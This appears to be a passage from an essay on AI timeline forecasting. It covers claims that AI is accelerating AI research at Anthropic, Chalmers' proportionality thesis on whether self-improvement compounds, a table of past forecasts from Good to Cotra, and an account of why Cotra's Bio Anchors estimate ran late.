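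Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached this threshold, but by early November its stock market listing documents said it might do so imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached it. She now works at METR, but she had no part in its assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. METR's central estimates are close to the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

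OpenAI, for its part, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Does the help compound?

A single, lasting doubling of pace is remarkable, but it would bring dates forward much less than one that leads to further doublings. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This requires that an increase in intelligence bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, a condition Chalmers identified in 2010 and called the *proportionality thesis*. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more capable, then after 50 generations the last is 117 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

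The first few generations look similar in both cases, so we can't tell from a year of faster progress which case applies. METR reported no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Ideas might also run out, or experiments might be impossible to speed up. And if human learning is already near a ceiling, as Cannell thinks, the feedback should fade soon after machines match people.

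### Dates that came and went

People have long tried to predict the year when machines will match or surpass human intelligence. Chalmers lists several early forecasts, including ones by the statistician I. J. Good, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

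| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | A machine far more intelligent than people by 2000 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI in 2010 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | An intelligence explosion by 2021 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level AI in 2040 |
| Kurzweil and Legg | about 2000 | Human-level AI in the late 2020s |
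| Chalmers | 2010 | Probably before 2100, but surprising before 2040 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Even odds of transformative AI by 2052 |

Good's prediction for 2000, Moravec's for 2010 and Yudkowsky's for 2021 were wrong. The other predictions could still prove right. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all relied on how many operations a brain does per second, but Moravec's two dates differ by thirty years, so the method leaves plenty of room for judgement.

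Most people in the field now think Cotra's forecast was too late, including Cotra, who had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part she said she had spent the least time on. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, an estimate based largely on one study of image recognition. The actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A 10¹²-fold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

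The dispute over worms and neurons therefore hardly affected the outcome, which depended almost entirely on the growth rate, and that had nothing to do with biology. A later version of the model, rerun with the corrected growth rates, gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because it agrees with current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast, and no one will know whether 2030 is right until much nearer the time.

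Forecasters who look only a year ahead have also underestimated the pace of progress recently. In March, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the 2026 predictions she had made in January for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Companies, by contrast, were expected to overestimate the pace. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

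Specialists' forecasts have differed by decades. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, have mostly expected full automation of AI programming between 2027 and the early 2030s. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption.

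Some of that gap comes from definitions, because doing every task better and more cheaply than people is a much higher bar than writing AI software. But the two dates would be close together if automated programmers quickly made everything else possible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether their help compounds, although the survey is also three years older than METR's evidence on the speed-up.

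Someone correcting a confident forecast would add a couple of decades based on Good and Moravec, but subtract a couple based on Cotra's report. Past forecasts don't show which correction to apply to one made today.
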